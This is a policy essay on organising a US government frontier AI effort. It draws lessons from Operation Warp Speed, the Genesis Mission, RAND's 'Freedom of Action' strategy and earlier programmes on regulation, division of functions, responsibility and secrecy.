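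Pfizer took no US money for development, only the government's promise to buy 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Like Pfizer, frontier AI companies can pay for their own research. An advance order might persuade them to build something with no commercial demand, such as a model trained on classified data, but they need such orders much less than Novavax did.

By early 2021 the US government had committed about $19 billion to Covid-19 vaccines, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Regulators authorised the first vaccine less than seven months after Operation Warp Speed began, but development had taken longer than that. Moderna's first human trial had started in March 2020, before the programme existed, and US agencies had funded the underlying science for years. In 2013, for example, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA offered Moderna up to $25 million to develop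 mRNA drugs.

### An outside regulator and some hidden contracts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) belonged to the health department but decided separately whether the vaccines were safe and effective. In autumn 2020 the White House resisted an FDA rule that would require a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. The rule made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, but the FDA published it on 6 October anyway. Its outside advisers then discussed the trial results in public before each of the first authorisations. A government that wanted the same arrangement for AI would first have to create the regulator, because no US agency can currently keep a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe.

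The programme was much less open about money. NPR reported in September 2020 that more than $6 billion of vaccine contracts had gone through Advanced Technology International, a private company that managed a group of defence contractors. The Pentagon used one of its flexible agreements, and the vaccine contracts did not appear in the usual public records. In July 2021 the Government Accountability Office found that the health department had also recorded such agreements as ordinary contracts, so the public could not tell how much the department was spending through them. Officials needed to sign contracts quickly, but they could have published the terms afterwards without delaying the vaccines.

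### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Its aim, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that US research productivity had been halving every 13 years. Other measures give different results, so officials could argue for years about whether Genesis had met its goal, which is harder to verify than NASA's Moon landing.

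Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. Around 15 federal agencies have joined and committed more than $5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The agencies include NASA, the National Science Foundation, the health department and the Pentagon. A consortium of companies, universities and charities had about 70 members by November 2026, up from about 40 in July.

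Companies have contributed to the Genesis Mission mostly in kind. By October 2026, 11 partners had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The companies set the prices of these products, so providing them may cost much less than $2.4 billion. The companies also benefit because scientists get used to their tools.

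In its first year the mission selected 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its experimental fusion machine. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a team from the University of California Irvine will use AI to manage underground reservoirs for geothermal power. These projects apply AI to particular scientific problems.

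Trump ordered the department to train models, but only "scientific foundation models" for research data. The department does not have the resources to compete at the frontier. Its largest announced AI machine, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is due to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly a fifth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The agencies and companies have promised about $7.5 billion in total. Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be less than a fifth of what Anthropic alone was spending on compute by late 2026. Genesis is therefore a national programme for using AI in science, and the companies still build the best models.

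### Which parts of Genesis are secret

Three of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons and check that existing ones still work. The mission's main product is the American Science and Security Platform, a system linking supercomputers, experiments and data. *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the department's public description of the programme, lists national security among the aims but does not identify which parts are classified. Trump's order requires the platform to follow classification rules and requires officials to vet its users.

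Weapons work is the obvious candidate for secrecy. In 2025 Los Alamos moved Venado, a supercomputer on which it had installed an OpenAI model, to a classified network. By contrast, the department publishes the names, leaders and purposes of its research awards, and in August 2026 it launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative. One department can evidently run open and secret AI work at the same time. But outsiders don't know how much of Genesis is secret, so they can't tell whether that share is growing.

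### The argument over money

Zhang reports that Gil rejects claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The mission's budget helps explain why scientists worry. Wilkinson reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The Senate's draft bill caps Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. In November 2026 the department was still operating at the previous year's funding levels.

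A ceiling limits what those offices may spend on Genesis but does not add money to their budgets. Unless Congress increases their total funding, spending more on AI projects will leave less for other work. That might be worthwhile if AI makes the remaining research much more productive, but not if it cuts experiments that produce the data the models need. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission would take a decade and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. Apollo's funding was more secure because Congress had endorsed the goal at the start.

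### Dividing a frontier AI effort by function

Operation Warp Speed assigned tasks by skill, and a government could do the same for frontier AI. The table lists who might lead each function at first and what should change that choice.

| Function | First lead | Main reason | Event that would justify a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and data centres | Civilian, under the Department of Energy | It understands the grid and owns suitable land | A serious attack on data centres, after which the military should guard them |
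| Training | Companies, on terms set by a civilian agency | They employ the skilled people, many of whom could not get clearances | Strong evidence that one coming model could decide a war, which could justify defence command of that model |
| Protection of weights | Defence and intelligence agencies, as inspectors and advisers | They know which foreign spies are trying to steal them | Companies repeatedly withstand realistic mock attacks and need less help |
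| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Security agencies for weapons and hacking, civilians for everything else | Some tests require secret knowledge | Testers withhold a warning the public needs, after which a civilian body should control warnings |
| Safety research | Civilian | Many outside scientists can check it | A discovery that mainly helps people remove safeguards, which should stay restricted |
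| Civilian deployment | Civilian | Hospitals, schools and firms have to trust the product | A released model gives novices real help with a mass-casualty weapon |
| Incident reporting | Civilian, with urgent cases copied to defence | People report mistakes more readily to a body that cannot punish them | A foreign state caused the incident |

Training is the most disputed function. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that government overreach would slow innovation and reduce foreign trust in American technology. Aschenbrenner would answer that a government waiting for proof of a decisive model would act too late. The government could partly address both concerns by giving security clearances to a reserve of researchers in advance and building one secure site that companies could move into. This would cost far less than putting the whole industry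 under military command, and the site would still be useful for classified work if the emergency never came.

The case for civilian control of model weights is that security agencies might use their access to influence research, so the table gives them the power to inspect but not to command. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that inspection and purchasing should also be in separate offices, because an inspector who reports to the office that buys the models could threaten a company with a bad security report during contract talks.

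Testing for dangerous capabilities has a working precedent. Anthropic's staff did not know which questions about nuclear physics would help a bomb-maker, because much of that information is classified. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, gave the company a list of warning signs that it could share with uncleared staff. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. The company could use the filter in a public product without the government revealing its weapons secrets. Biological risks are harder to handle this way because much of the relevant knowledge is already in published papers, so civilian health scientists would need a larger role.

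Aviation is a model for incident reporting. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and reported it to their company, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration then asked pilots to report errors, but many distrusted an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead and removing the names. AI companies now report incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, and one of its leaders has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. The threat may lead companies to report incidents too large to hide, but it will make them less willing to volunteer near misses.

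Civilian leaders of deployment should also prepare for failures. In a paper on resilience to AI incidents, RAND argues that lasting competitive advantage depends more on how people deploy models than on how models are developed. It sees a role for firms, cities and states as well as the national government. For example, a hospital that can keep working when its AI system fails does not have to wait for a federal agency to solve the problem.

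### RAND's strategy of keeping options open

Any division of functions depends partly on a guess about what AI will turn out to do. In September 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which recommends spending money now so that the government can change course later. RAND calls this approach "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026) lists its four parts in *Import AI 473*.

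1. An ecosystem in which people and AI can coexist. The government would invest in safety, tools that preserve human control, and ways to share AI's benefits.
2. A security architecture, with the means to see what AI systems can do at home and abroad, verify international agreements and regulate the technology.
3. National security agencies that have adapted to AI.
4. Citizens, firms and governments that can respond to trouble, with better information, useful AI applications and emergency plans.

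RAND compares seven simpler strategies that a government might be tempted to adopt outright. In three, the United States tries to live with advanced AI by dominating it, developing it jointly with other countries including China, or preparing society through voluntary safeguards. Three others are based on the assumption that the technology is too dangerous to develop freely: a verified global halt, an American halt backed by force against foreign projects, and, as a last resort, hardened settlements where some people could survive. The seventh is acceleration, which relies on markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe.

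The right choice depends on five unknowns: how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether people and AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree to restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress AI projects. If the United States could gain and keep a decisive lead, acting alone might make sense. If danger is close, it should buy time and build defences.

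These uncertainties affect different functions in the table. Evidence that a decisive lead was possible would strengthen the case for defence command of training, while civilian inspectors and public safety tests would be easier to justify if there were evidence that countries could restrain themselves, since other governments would want to check American compliance. Most of RAND's four parts would be useful either way. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had earlier proposed a similar combination of a coexistence ecosystem and a security architecture. Matt Chessen, the advocate of an Apollo-style programme, co-wrote that paper.

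Keeping options open has limits, because some decisions are hard to reverse. A company cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, and a government that merges the leading companies cannot easily restore competition between them. An option is also useful only if the government recognises when to use it. If superintelligence arrived within months of the first clear warning, agencies without trained staff or legal authority could do little. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes. The United States does spend something on brakes, through the testing agreements and the Super Intelligence Force, but much more money is certainly going into the engine.

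### Who is responsible when several bodies lead?

A programme with several leaders may have nobody to blame when a task is neglected. Operation Warp Speed had this problem at the end of 2020. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the new year, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by 30 December, although the federal government had delivered more than 12 million doses. The manufacturers, the Pentagon and the health department had each done much of their own job. The delay came at the next step, vaccination, which the federal government had mostly left to states and cities, whose health departments were short of staff and money.

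A more expensive failure happened at a factory in Baltimore. In June 2020 the government agreed to pay Emergent BioSolutions $628 million, largely to reserve space for making vaccines there. That month, a programme official warned that the plant would need close monitoring. Workers later contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, and congressional investigators reported in 2022 that almost 400 million doses had been wasted because of poor quality control. The health department was paying for the plant, the FDA could inspect it, and two drug companies depended on it, but none had full control. After the contamination became known, the government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of vaccine production at the plant and moved AstraZeneca's work elsewhere.

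Responsibility was clearer where the programme had named one person. When states received fewer doses than they expected in December 2020, Perna said publicly that the mistake was his and that he was correcting it. A unified command does not guarantee clear responsibility, since the officials who launched Challenger belonged to a single agency and still never heard the engineers' objection. Programmes should name one person for each function and another for each handover. In an AI programme, the most important handover is between testing and release. The law should specify in advance who decides, and how long they have, if testers find a dangerous ability and the deployment agency wants to proceed.

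A joint programme also ends with a handover. The health department took over the vaccine effort alone at the start of 2022. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found it unclear whether the department was ready for all the tasks the Pentagon had led, because it had not addressed the loss of military staff with specialised skills. The risk would be greater for AI, because the work has no obvious end point. After relying on the Pentagon for security or testing for ten years, a civilian agency might no longer have the staff to take those jobs back.

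### Will the secret part grow?

Secrecy tends to spread because officials can lose their careers for releasing something dangerous but rarely suffer for keeping something harmless secret. A document that combines open research with one classified fact becomes classified as a whole, so closer cooperation makes more material secret. Thomas Kean, who led the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. In a mixed AI programme, safety researchers who use results from classified tests might no longer be able to publish their own work.

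The space shuttle shows that a civilian programme can contain secret work without becoming secret itself. Between 1985 and 1992 NASA flew about ten missions for the Pentagon, most of them classified. It kept the launch time of the first secret until nine minutes before lift-off. NASA continued to fly public missions with the same shuttles. After the Challenger disaster, the Pentagon moved most of its satellites back to ordinary rockets. A satellite is a separate object that technicians can load in secret, but secret and public AI work may use the same model. A fault discovered in the secret version may therefore also exist in the product that millions of people use. Any mixed programme would need a rule requiring staff who find such a fault to report it to the team responsible for the public version, with the classified details removed.

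Regular review can limit secrecy, but only if the reviewer has a reason to want openness. Under a 1951 law, secrecy orders on US patent applications expire after a year unless the government renews them. Around 6,000 have been in force in recent years, and officials have usually lifted only a few dozen a year. The agencies that asked for the orders also recommend whether to renew them.

The United States had a better process for reviewing the errors it deliberately added to the civilian GPS signal. In 1996 President Clinton put the Pentagon and the Department of Transportation jointly in charge of GPS policy. He announced plans to end the errors within a decade and said that, from 2000, the president would decide each year whether to keep them. Clinton ended them in May 2000, the first year of the reviews. A government that classified part of an AI programme could similarly publish a general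 list of what is secret, give each restriction an end date, and require the agreement of a civilian agency that needs the information before renewing it.
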